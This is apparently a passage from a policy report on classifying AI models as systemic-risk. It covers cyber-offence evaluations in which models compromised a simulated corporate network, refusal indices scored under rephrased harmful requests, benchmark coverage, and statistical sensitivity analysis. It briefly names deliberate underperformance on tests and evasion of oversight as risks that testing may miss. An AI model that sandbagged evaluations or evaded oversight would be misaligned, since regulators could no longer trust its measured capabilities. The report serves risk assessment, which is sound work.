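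OpenAI did not average its own successes with Irregular's failures. That is reasonable for hard tests, because one break-in shows that a model is capable of breaking in, while a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used the wrong tools. But the condition requires "many" products, and a browser and an operating system are only two, so OpenAI had to generalise from a small number of demonstrations and from Irregular's successes against browsers, phones and databases that were not fully hardened.

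The evidence for AI self-improvement is harder to check. Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which the company says is below its threshold for High. The card does not give the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to it.

Two days after the Critical finding, OpenAI released the model. Its management had decided, on the advice of its own safety group, that the new safeguards were sufficient. The company had been willing to delay parts of Astra's development, but the same managers decided both how dangerous the model was and whether they could sell it.

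### The UK's outside check

In December the AI Security Institute, an outside body, published evidence on the same question. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network has stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones and, unlike them, no planted way in for models to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months on Zero Energy with a security firm, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

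| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at its launch in November. According to Constantin, the institute said its results support the Critical rating for both models.

Zero Energy adds evidence that OpenAI's case lacked. The attacks on a browser and an operating system mainly concern the ability to exploit individual products. The institute's test required a complete attack on a defended network, which is much closer to the condition about carrying out attacks from start to finish.

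The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face. The missing safeguards do not weaken the finding, because the level describes what a model can do, and the safeguards are OpenAI's response to that capability. The head start matters more, because without a repeat of the test nobody can say how many runs would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

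### When tests repeat each other

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 78% of the time on this network. But a regulator wants to know how it would perform on other networks, and for that question the 12 runs are not much better than one. A lucky feature of Zero Energy, or an error in its setup, could help the model in every run.

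Bayes' rule shows how much such repetition matters:

odds of danger after a result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a dangerous model would produce the result, divided by the chance that a harmless one would. If 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones pass a test, the ratio for a pass is 4, so a pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 4.

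Take a model with a 10% prior probability of being dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. After one pass the odds are 4 to 9, or 31%. If the model also passes a second, independent test of the same strength, they rise to 16 to 9, and the probability is

16 / (16 + 9) = 64%

If the second test instead consists of the first test's questions reworded, every model that passed the first test also passes the second, whether it is dangerous or not. The second pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that the model is dangerous stays at 31%. A regulator who designates models above 50% would designate this one only by counting the same evidence twice.

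Most pairs of tests are somewhere in between. If, among models that passed the first test, 90% of the dangerous ones and 45% of the harmless ones pass the second, then passing the second test doubles the odds that a model is dangerous. The odds become 8 to 9, a probability of 47%.

The same arithmetic, applied to OpenAI's four biology tests, shows how much a minor scoring choice can matter. This illustration assumes that each pass favours danger 4 to 1, each failure favours harmlessness 4 to 1, and the tests are independent. With the plain scores, two passes and two failures cancel, which leaves the probability at 10%. With the adjusted scores, three passes and one failure raise it to 64%. The finding would therefore depend on how refusals are scored on a single 60-question test. In reality, all four tests concern laboratory know-how, so they overlap and the difference should be smaller.

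The best remedy is to choose tests that would go wrong for different reasons. OpenAI's attacks on real products and the institute's simulated network differ in their targets, designers and tasks. The agreement between their results is therefore stronger evidence than results from another set of browser flaws would have been.

### An index of dangerous behaviour

Several groups publish danger scores for AI. For example, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rate biological AI tools, and Concordia AI runs a risk monitoring platform. The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index is the closest to the EU's rules because it follows the four main systemic risks in the code of practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes how the index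 works and applies it to 18 models.

The researchers took 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks. Models may have memorised the originals, so they rewrote each item in four ways, for example in a more casual tone, and placed it in a realistic work scenario. Language models or fixed rules grade the responses. A high score means the model behaved safely, usually by refusing a harmful request.

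The user of the index chooses how to combine the results. The average view uses all the rewritten versions and the scenario, while the worst-case view keeps only the lowest score for each item. These five models show the difference:

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
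| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Llama and Gemma have about the same average score, but Llama's worst-case score is much lower, so someone who keeps rephrasing a harmful request is more likely to get an answer from Llama. The worst-case score is more relevant to deliberate misuse than the average.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, though. If a model fails each of five versions of an item 10% of the time, independently, it scores 90% on average but only 59% (0.9^5) in the worst case, where it must pass all five. If it always fails on the same items, both scores are 90%. Rewriting may also have changed the request in some items. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample kept the original harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did.

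The published scores for whole companies match a simple average of the four risks. xAI, for example, scores 71.2 for cyber offence, 41.4 for manipulation and 59.6 overall. A good score on one hazard therefore offsets a bad score on another, which a danger score should avoid.

Refusing a request is different from being unable to fulfil it. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and its willing answers may be of little use to an attacker. The index therefore lets users bring in general capability with the formula

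score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is a capability score from the firm Artificial Analysis, and w is the weight on capability. Take a strong model with s = 85 and c = 65, and a weak one with s = 45 and c = 15. With no weight on capability, they score 85 and 45. With w = 0.5, they score 55 and 62, so the weak model now looks safer. The order reverses at a weight of about 0.42, and nothing in the data says which side of that figure is right.

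The capability score is also general, so it could miss a model's unusual skill in virology. A regulator could replace it with a separate capability test for each hazard and keep the rest of the formula.

Of the 21 people who tried the index, 20 felt they understood what the score means, but only 10 felt they understood what it does not represent. A single letter grade for "systemic risk" would probably lead to the same overconfidence in a legal setting.

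### The dangers that common benchmarks leave out

No way of combining scores can reveal a danger that none of the tests cover. To see how large this problem is, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, sorted 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks according to the capabilities and tendencies in the EU's code of practice. A language model did the sorting, after the researchers had checked it against human experts on 597 questions. They then worked out how many questions bear on each of the four systemic risks:

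| Systemic risk | Share of questions that bear on it | Questions about the dangerous skill itself |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on persuading or deceiving people |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 1.7% | 17 on such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on attacking computer systems |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading. Most of those questions could expose false statements or social bias, and the researchers classed a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question as a possible false statement. Only about a third of 1% of the questions test whether a model can persuade or deceive. The percentages may also include some questions more than once, because one question can belong to several categories.

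The finding concerns general benchmarks and one test of bias. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests such as HumanEval, and their six benchmarks do not include specialised tests of dangerous capabilities like those in the Astra system card, which cover AI research and cyberattacks in some depth. The finding therefore does not show that nobody tests for loss of control. But if a regulator builds a composite indicator from the benchmarks that most developers report, the indicator gives almost no weight to three of the four systemic risks, however carefully the regulator sets the formal weights.

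### From test scores to probabilities of harm

Analysts can build a risk model instead of adding up scores. They break a possible attack into steps and ask experts how much an AI model with given test results would help at each step. The result is a probability or an amount of damage, which an official can compare with other risks. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has been developing such risk models for AI-assisted cyberattacks since 2025.

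The earlier example of an absolute cut-off assumed that an AI model raises the success rate of criminal attacks from 2% to 3%. A risk model would have to explain where the 3% comes from. Suppose an attack has three steps, and without AI the attackers complete them with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 20%:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%

The AI model solves 60% of the tasks in a test that resembles the second step. Experts estimate that attackers with such a model would complete that step 30% of the time, which gives

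0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3%

With 1,000 attempts a year and €5 million of damage per success, the model adds €50 million a year, as before.

Unlike an index score, each number here has a meaning, and people can dispute it. A strong result on the second step adds little to the estimated risk if attackers almost always fail at the third, but it would raise an index score regardless. The analyst can also include safeguards, which reduce the number of useful answers, and the number of users, which affects how many people make an attempt. Two tests of the same step inform a single estimate, so the analyst is less likely to count the same evidence twice.

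The estimate of 30% is the weak point. If one expert says 22% and another says 60%, the extra damage comes out at €10 million or €200 million a year, which fall on opposite sides of a €40 million cut-off. Errors also multiply, so if the experts overestimate the chance of success at each of the three steps by a fifth, the overall success rate comes out 73% too high. The number of attempts and the amount of damage are uncertain too, and severe attacks are too rare to check the result against experience.

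Experts can also be wrong in the same direction. The builders of Zero Energy knew current models well and had advice from the national cybersecurity agency, yet both Astra models solved it the first time the institute tested them. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote in a post that Constantin quotes, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Averaging many experts' opinions does not correct an error they share, just as repeating a test does not correct an error common to every run.

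Saturated tests are also a problem, because every model with a full score gets the same estimate. The experts would need a harder test and a new round of questions for each generation of models.

Defenders of risk models can answer that an index contains the same guesses in a less visible form. A weight of 0.25 on a hacking test is also a claim about how much hacking skill matters, but nobody has to say what it means in attacks or euros. That is a good argument for using risk models to choose tests and to find the step where an AI model makes the most difference, but a weaker one for designating an AI model because its expected damage comes to €50 million rather than €40 million. A regulator can better justify its decision with a demonstrated break-in, or with an easy test that the AI model clearly fails, and can use the risk model to decide what to do about the cases in between.

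## Testing whether the classification holds under other reasonable choices

A regulator who has settled on signals, scales, weights, a combination rule and a cut-off has made many choices that another careful official could have made differently. The obvious check is to change one choice at a time and see whether any model changes class. But that can miss a problem that appears only when two choices change together. These are Model A's scores with two estimates of its business users, two sets of weights and a cut-off of 0.5:

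| | 5,000 users | 6,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.48 (out) | 0.50 (in) |
| Weight 0.6 on compute | 0.55 (in) | 0.56 (in) |

Suppose the regulator starts with 6,000 users and a weight of 0.6 on compute. Changing either the weights or the number of users alone leaves model A in the class, but changing both takes it out. An official who tested the two changes only separately would miss this and call the result robust.

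### Drawing thousands of combinations

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed two kinds of analysis to judge how far people can rely on a ranking of countries. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the result varies, and sensitivity analysis traces the variation back to particular choices. All three researchers also worked on the OECD Handbook, which turns the idea into a procedure. For a risk class, it looks like this:

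1. List every choice (such as the scale, the weights, the combination rule and the cut-off) and every uncertain input (such as estimated compute, user numbers and test scores).
2. Give each choice a set of options and each input a range, and decide how likely each value is.
3. Draw one value for each at random, and classify all the models with that combination.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
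5. Report, for each model, the share of draws that put it in the class.

The analyst has to rule out combinations of choices that make no sense. For example, a geometric mean does not work with z-scores, because about half of them are negative. Running many draws is rarely a problem, since each draw only repeats a calculation on existing test results. A share of 35% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points with 100 draws, but only 0.7 points with 5,000.

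The result depends on the options in step 2. Model A is in the class in three of the four combinations above, or 75%. If the analyst adds a third set of weights, with 0.6 on business users, A falls outside the class under both user estimates and its share drops to 50%. The share measures how often A is in the class across the listed options, not the probability that A is dangerous or belongs in the class. The regulator should publish the list of options before running the analysis, because anyone who has seen the results can add options until a model looks safe or suspicious.

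### Finding the choices that matter

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure how much of the variation in a result comes from each choice or input. Let Y be 1 if a model is in the class and 0 if it is out, and let Xᵢ be one of the choices. E stands for an average and V for the variance, a measure of spread. The first-order index is

Sᵢ = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / V(Y)

To calculate how much of the uncertainty comes from choice i alone, the analyst fixes that choice at one option, lets everything else vary, and records the share of draws that put the model in the class. The analyst repeats this for each option and measures how much the share changes between options. A high value means settling this choice alone would remove much of the uncertainty.

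The total index works the other way round:

Tᵢ = E[V(Y | all choices except Xᵢ)] / V(Y)

To compute the total index for choice i, the analyst fixes all the other choices, checks whether the class changes when i varies, and averages over all the settings of the other choices. If the total index is zero, choice i never changes the class, and the regulator can pick any option for it.

For Model A, the share in the class is 3/4, so V(Y) is 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875. With 5,000 users, half of the weightings put A in the class, and with 6,000 users both do. The variance of 0.5 and 1 is 0.0625, which gives a first-order index of

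0.0625 / 0.1875 = 1/3

To calculate the total index for the number of users, the analyst holds the weights fixed. With equal weights, the number of users decides A's class, and the variance is 0.25. With a weight of 0.6 on compute, the number of users makes no difference, and the variance is 0. The average of the two variances is 0.125, so the total index is 0.125 / 0.1875, or 2/3. Both indices have the same values for the weights. Each choice alone therefore accounts for a third of the variation. The remaining third comes from the interaction between them, which a test of one choice at a time would miss.

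The Handbook calculated these indices for 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index. Countries moved an average of almost three places from their original rank.

| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Combination rule | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Leaving out one indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Which of 20 experts sets the weights | 0.068 | 0.402 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 |
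| Normalisation | 0.000 | 0.008 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.5, so half of the variation comes from combinations of choices. The weighting method seems negligible by itself, but it is involved in a third of the variation. For example, the Netherlands ranked from 6th to 16th depending on how the analysts paired weighting methods with combination rules.

When the analysts assumed everyone had agreed on a weighted sum, the ranking became much more stable. The weighting method and the choice of experts then mattered most, with total indices of about 0.6 each. An AI regulator might conclude that it should settle the combination rule before arguing about weights.

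The finding that normalisation hardly matters is less likely to apply to AI risk classification. The Handbook compared min-max scores, z-scores and raw values, but not linear and logarithmic scales. For training compute, switching from a linear to a logarithmic scale can raise the score of a model at the EU threshold from 0.02 to 0.54.

Sobol indices can be calculated only for models whose classification changes between draws, because a model that is in the class in every draw, or in none, has no variation to explain. They also divide the variation cleanly among the inputs only if the inputs are independent. Estimates of a model's parameter count and training compute are not independent, because one is often derived from the other.

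### The JRC study's own tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their method for the AI Act by disturbing their table of 33 models and four benchmarks and then ranking the models again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which counts the pairs of models that swap places:

τ = 1 − 2 × (swapped pairs / all pairs)

It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses completely. Since 33 models form 528 pairs, the published values can be converted back into numbers of swaps:

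| Change to the table | Kendall's τ | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 on every score | 0.966 | 9 |
| The same with 0.05 | 0.913 | 23 |
| The same with 0.1 | 0.818 | 48 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 | 31 to 53 |

For the highest noise level, the study gives two values, 0.7208 and 0.8182. Only the second corresponds to a whole number of swaps, so the first is probably left over from an earlier version. The whole numbers also suggest that the researchers drew the noise only once at each level, while the Handbook's procedure calls for thousands of draws.

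They also removed models at random, which made little difference. With 20 of the 33 models gone, the average correlation over 100 repetitions was still 0.978.

Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", although they also call the tests preliminary and ask for a more rigorous analysis. Their conclusion is fair for the ranking, but a regulator who has to apply a cut-off needs to know more than whether the ranking is robust.

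### A stable ranking can have unstable classes

Kendall's correlation gives every swap in rank the same weight, but only swaps across the cut-off affect the class. If Mistral Large and GPT-4o, the reference model, trade places and nothing else changes, the correlation is still 0.996, but Mistral Large enters the class. If the order of the 24 models below GPT-4o is reversed, the correlation falls to −0.05, but no model changes class.

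To find out how stable the classes are, one can work out how much noise in the test results moves a model's combined score. The score is a weighted sum of the four results. If the published weights stay fixed and each result has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.025, the variance of the score is

0.025² × (2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) = 0.000625 × 26.66 = 0.0167

and its standard deviation is the square root, 0.129. Mistral Large scores 0.942 and the cut-off is 0.993, a gap of 0.051. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

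0.051 / 0.129 = 0.40

A normally distributed error exceeds 0.40 standard deviations in the upward direction about 35% of the time, so Mistral Large enters the class in about 35% of draws. Qwen2.5-72B is 0.115 above the cut-off, or 0.89 standard deviations, and drops out in about 19%. The same calculation for other models, with the cut-off fixed at 0.993, gives these shares:

| Model | Distance from the cut-off | In the class with noise of 0.025 | In the class with noise of 0.05 |
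|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.786 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +0.344 | 99.6% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.115 | 81% | 67% |
| Mistral Large | −0.051 | 35% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.195 | 7% | 23% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | −0.254 | 2% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.470 | under 0.1% | 3% |

At the lower noise level, the study found a rank correlation of 0.966, but at least one model changes class in about half of the draws. A provider whose model is near the cut-off will care only about the class.

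Hobbhahn and colleagues describe even these disturbances as big. Whether 0.025 is big depends on the test. GPQA-diamond has about 200 questions, and GPT-4o answers 44% of them correctly, so the sampling error of that result is

√(0.44 × 0.56 / 200) = 0.035

which is larger than the smallest disturbance in the study. With 1,000 questions it would be 0.016. Noise of 0.025 is therefore too little for GPQA-diamond and too much for a test with thousands of questions, such as MMLU-Pro. The study recommends averaging three runs on most of the benchmarks. That reduces the randomness in a model's answers, but it does not reduce the error that comes from having only 200 questions.

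### Errors that two models share

GPT-4o's score, which sets the cut-off, has its own error, but the analysis so far has treated the cut-off as fixed. If the errors of two models were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation √2 times that of one score, and Mistral Large would enter the class in 39% of draws.

The errors are not independent, though, because both models answered the same questions. If GPQA-diamond happens to contain unusually many questions on a topic that language models find easy, both scores are too high, and much of the error disappears from the difference. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, and a standard deviation of σ for each score, the standard deviation of the difference is

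σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

| Correlation of the errors | Standard deviation of the difference | Mistral Large enters | Qwen2.5-72B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.183 | 39% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.129 | 35% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 0.082 | 27% | 8% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the two effects cancel, so the result is the same as with a fixed cut-off. At higher correlations, Qwen is fairly secure in the class, while Mistral Large remains borderline.

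A regulator can estimate the shared error if it has each model's answers to individual questions, not just its total score. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong add uncertainty to the difference between their scores. If two models have similar scores and their results differ on 40 of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is about √40 / 200, or 3.2 percentage points. If their results differ on 98 questions, which is roughly what independent errors would produce, the standard error is about 5 points. In the simulation, the analyst should draw a random set of questions and score all models on it, instead of adding separate noise to each model's score.

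Neither approach covers systematic errors, such as weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance or DeepSeek-R1's broken test runs. The analyst has to allow for these separately when setting the ranges in step 2.

### How auditors test official indices

The Joint Research Centre has audited more than 100 composite indicators, including Yale and Columbia universities' Environmental Performance Index. It regularly audits the Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization combines 78 indicators to rank 139 economies. In *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025) checked the data and the correlations among the indicators, then recalculated the ranking 5,000 times.

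In each run they drew new weights for the index's seven main components, between 10% and 30% for the five that measure innovation inputs and between 40% and 60% for the two that measure outputs. They set these ranges separately to keep inputs and outputs at equal standing, which is one of the index's principles. They also chose at random among three ways of handling missing data, and between the arithmetic mean and means that let high scores offset low ones less, such as the geometric mean.

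For each economy they report the median rank and a 90% interval, which contains the middle 90% of the simulated ranks:

- The interval is less than 10 places wide for 85 of the 139 economies.
- For seven economies it is more than 20 places wide. The widest is that of Brunei Darussalam, which ranks 88th and has an interval of 33 places.
- The published rank lies within the interval for every economy, and for 73% it is fewer than three places from the median.

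The auditors advise readers not to take the ranks of the seven economies with such wide intervals at face value. Before 2016, more than 40 economies had intervals this wide. The number fell because the index began to include only economies with data on at least 66% of the indicators in each of its two halves. A risk classification cannot adopt that rule unchanged, because it would exempt developers that disclose too little, but the figures suggest that better disclosure would stabilize the classification more than a more sophisticated formula would.

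The audit has some weaknesses as a model for AI regulation. It did not vary the normalisation or the choice of indicators. In the Handbook's example, leaving out a single indicator was among the most influential changes, so the published intervals may be too narrow. The auditor is also not entirely independent, because the JRC audits indices at their developers' request and agreed the rules for weights and outliers in this index jointly with its developers. Lagüera González and colleagues also stress that statistical soundness is necessary but not sufficient for a good index.

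The EU's innovation scoreboard is a closer parallel to a risk classification than an interval of ranks is, because it sorts member states into four groups, with cut-offs at 70%, 100% and 125% of the EU average. According to the European Commission's *What is the European Innovation Scoreboard (EIS)*, Cyprus and Hungary each dropped a group in 2025, although their scores had risen by 17.6 and 16.2 percentage points since 2018, more than the EU's 12.6. The Commission had revised the indicators for that edition, which may explain part of the drop. An AI regulator that revises its tests should classify the models with both the old and the new set, so that providers can see which models changed class only because of the revision.

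### Always in, always out or dependent

The most useful way to report the result is to divide the models into three groups: those always in the class, those always out, and those whose class depends on particular choices. If the analysis includes test errors, random noise will occasionally move any model across the cut-off, so "always" has to mean at least a set percentage of the time. With that percentage at 95% and noise of 0.025, the third group is Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini. Missing a dangerous model usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the regulator might require 99% before declaring a model out, which would add Nova Pro to the third group.

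For each dependent model, the report should list the choices responsible, because they are more useful to a provider or a court than a figure such as "35%" alone. The entry for Mistral Large could state that the model is excluded under a plain average, that it is included under a geometric mean or with slightly more weight on mathematics, and that test error alone would lead to its inclusion about a third of the time.

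The analyst's next step depends on whether the uncertainty is about facts, which more evidence can settle, or about choices. If the class depends on an undisclosed compute figure or an estimated number of users, the regulator should ask the provider. If it depends on test error, more questions will help, but perhaps not enough. To reduce Qwen's chance of dropping out to 5%, the error on each test would have to fall to about 0.0135, which takes about 1,300 questions if the model answers about 44% correctly. The same certainty for Mistral Large would take nearly 7,000 questions, assuming the scores stay the same. Asking 1,300 questions is feasible, but asking 7,000 is hardly worth the expense for a model that is almost level with the reference.

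Testing cannot determine the right weight for mathematics or how far one skill should make up for another. The regulator has to decide these questions from the purpose of the class, preferably before it knows which models each option would include. It should not settle them by majority vote among the draws, since a model that is in the class in 55% of draws could fall below half when another option is added to the list. If good reasons support both options, the consequences of the two possible errors are a better guide.

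## Which models change class when the rule changes

Rules can disagree even about models that are nowhere near a cut-off, because some well-known models are clearly in the risk class on one signal and clearly outside it on another. The best-documented cases are from 2024, when their developers still published enough information to calculate training compute.

### Three models from 2024

Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B are open-weight models in the JRC table. The compute cut-off is the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP, and the capability cut-off is GPT-4o's combined score of 0.993. A weighted score gives equal weight to compute, measured on the logarithmic scale from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, and the plain average of the four tests. Its cut-off is 0.57, the score of a model exactly at both cut-offs, with 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4o's test average of 0.638.

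| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Combined test score | Compute alone | Capability alone | Either | Both | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.523 | in | out | in | out | in (0.62) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.827 | out | in | in | out | out (0.55) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.108 | out | in | in | out | out (0.56) |

The compute figures follow from the developers' own papers. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP directly, and 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens lead to the same number. For DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model, the formula needs the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) also assumes in its estimates for open models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

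6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek also reports using 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, which can be used to check the compute estimate. At a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second and 30% utilisation, that is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure could be higher because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format, but even twice this estimate is below 10^25 FLOP.

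Qwen2.5-72B is closer to the 10^25 FLOP line. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, which works out to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. But Alibaba's Qwen team also used older Qwen2 models to generate some of the training text and filter the rest. Running a 72-billion-parameter model once over all 18 trillion tokens to filter them would have taken another 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to just over 10^25. A smaller filter model would have kept the total below the line, and it is debatable whether filtering counts as training compute.

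Without the Qwen paper, an analyst could easily have put Qwen2.5-72B in the wrong class. Epoch AI has a method for inferring compute from benchmark scores, which it tested on models whose compute it knew. The method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B, about twice the true figure and over the threshold, and overestimated DeepSeek-V2 by a factor of 4.6. It assigns each model the compute that a typical model would need for the same scores, so an unusually efficient model looks like an ordinary large one. A regulator who estimates missing compute figures this way will therefore miss many of the conflicts between compute and capability. The figure for GPT-4o, also 3.8 × 10^25, is an estimate of this kind.

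Llama's result on capability depends on the choice of tests. GPT-4o beats it on all four JRC tests. GPT-4o also leads on similar versions of those tests in Meta's own results, though by only 0.7 to 2.8 percentage points. But Meta's comparison has 16 results, and Llama beats GPT-4o on nine of them, including those for following instructions and using tools. A regulator who had picked four tests from those nine would have put Llama in the class.

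With equal weights, the weighted score classifies all three models as compute alone does, because compute varies more on its scale than the test averages do. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is 0.12 below the threshold on compute but only 0.08 above it on the tests. Llama is in the class if compute has at least 24% of the weight, DeepSeek-V3 if compute has at most 39%, and Qwen if compute has at most 25%. All three are in the class only if compute has 24% or 25% of the weight, which nobody would choose without first seeing the results.

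### Nine models from late 2026

The same exercise is harder for current models. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, and there seem to be no sourced compute estimates for any of the late-2026 models below. The example that follows uses cut-offs chosen for illustration and does not determine any model's legal status.

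The capability signal is the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Private questions or answers make up 60% of it, which reduces contamination. The six rules are:

- Compute alone: more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute.
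- Capability alone: an index score of at least 57, which is the score of GPT-6 Astra, the reference model.
- Either: at least one of these two conditions.
- Both: both conditions.
- Weighted score: half the weight on compute and half on the index, with a cut-off of 0.69.
- Reach alone: at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Here, unlike under the Act, this is enough on its own.

With C for training compute, the weighted score is

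½ × (log C − 23) / 4 + ½ × index / 65

where 65 is the score of the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The cut-off is again the score of a model exactly on both lines. Ten times more compute makes up for about 16 index points. Since compute is mostly unknown, the last column of this table turns the question around and gives the compute at which each model would reach the cut-off.

| Model | Index score | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute needed for the weighted cut-off |
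|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | not known | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | not known | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | not known | 6.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | not known | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | not known | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | roughly 5 × 10^24 to 10^25, or more | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | at most 46 | not known | at least 4.8 × 10^25 |
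| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | not known | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | not known | 8.1 × 10^26 |

Artificial Analysis published the scores for the two OpenAI models and Gemini 4 Carbon in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the score for Fable in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and the score for Muse Spark in *Muse Spark 1.3*. Raschka (2026) lists the score for Mistral Large 4. The score for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is at most 46, because Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with that score in October.

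The range for Kimi is a rough estimate. K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so if all its 2.8 trillion parameters were in the experts, 50 billion would be active for each token. Any parameters outside the experts would raise that number. Training on 15.5 trillion tokens, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2, would take 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on 36 trillion, the figure *UberWeb* gives for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, would take 1.1 × 10^25. The model would reach the 10^25 line at about 33 trillion tokens, and K3.1 Pro's extra post-training would add to its compute.

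None of the rules includes modality. Fable and GPT-6 Astra accept text and images, and Muse Spark also accepts video. Raschka points out that the index consists mainly of English text tasks, some with images, so any dangerous skill that depends on video would probably not show up in Muse Spark's score.

| Model | Compute alone | Capability alone | Either | Both | Weighted score | Reach alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
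| Claude Fable 5.2 | likely in | in | in | likely in | likely in | ? |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | likely in | in | in | likely in | likely in | ? |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | likely in | in | in | likely in | likely in | ? |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | ? | in | in | ? | ? | ? |
| Gemini 4 Argon | ? | out | ? | out | ? | ? |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | ? | out | ? | out | likely out | ? |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | ? | out | ? | out | ? | ? |
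| Muse Spark 1.3 | ? | out | ? | out | ? | ? |
| Mistral Large 4 | ? | out | ? | out | likely out | ? |

The top three models are rated "likely in" because of estimates of their predecessors' training compute. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and, more speculatively, 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It also thought Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was over 10^25 but gave no figure. GPT-6.2 Astra would be under the 10^25 line only if OpenAI trained it with less than a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute, which is possible but unlikely for a flagship model.

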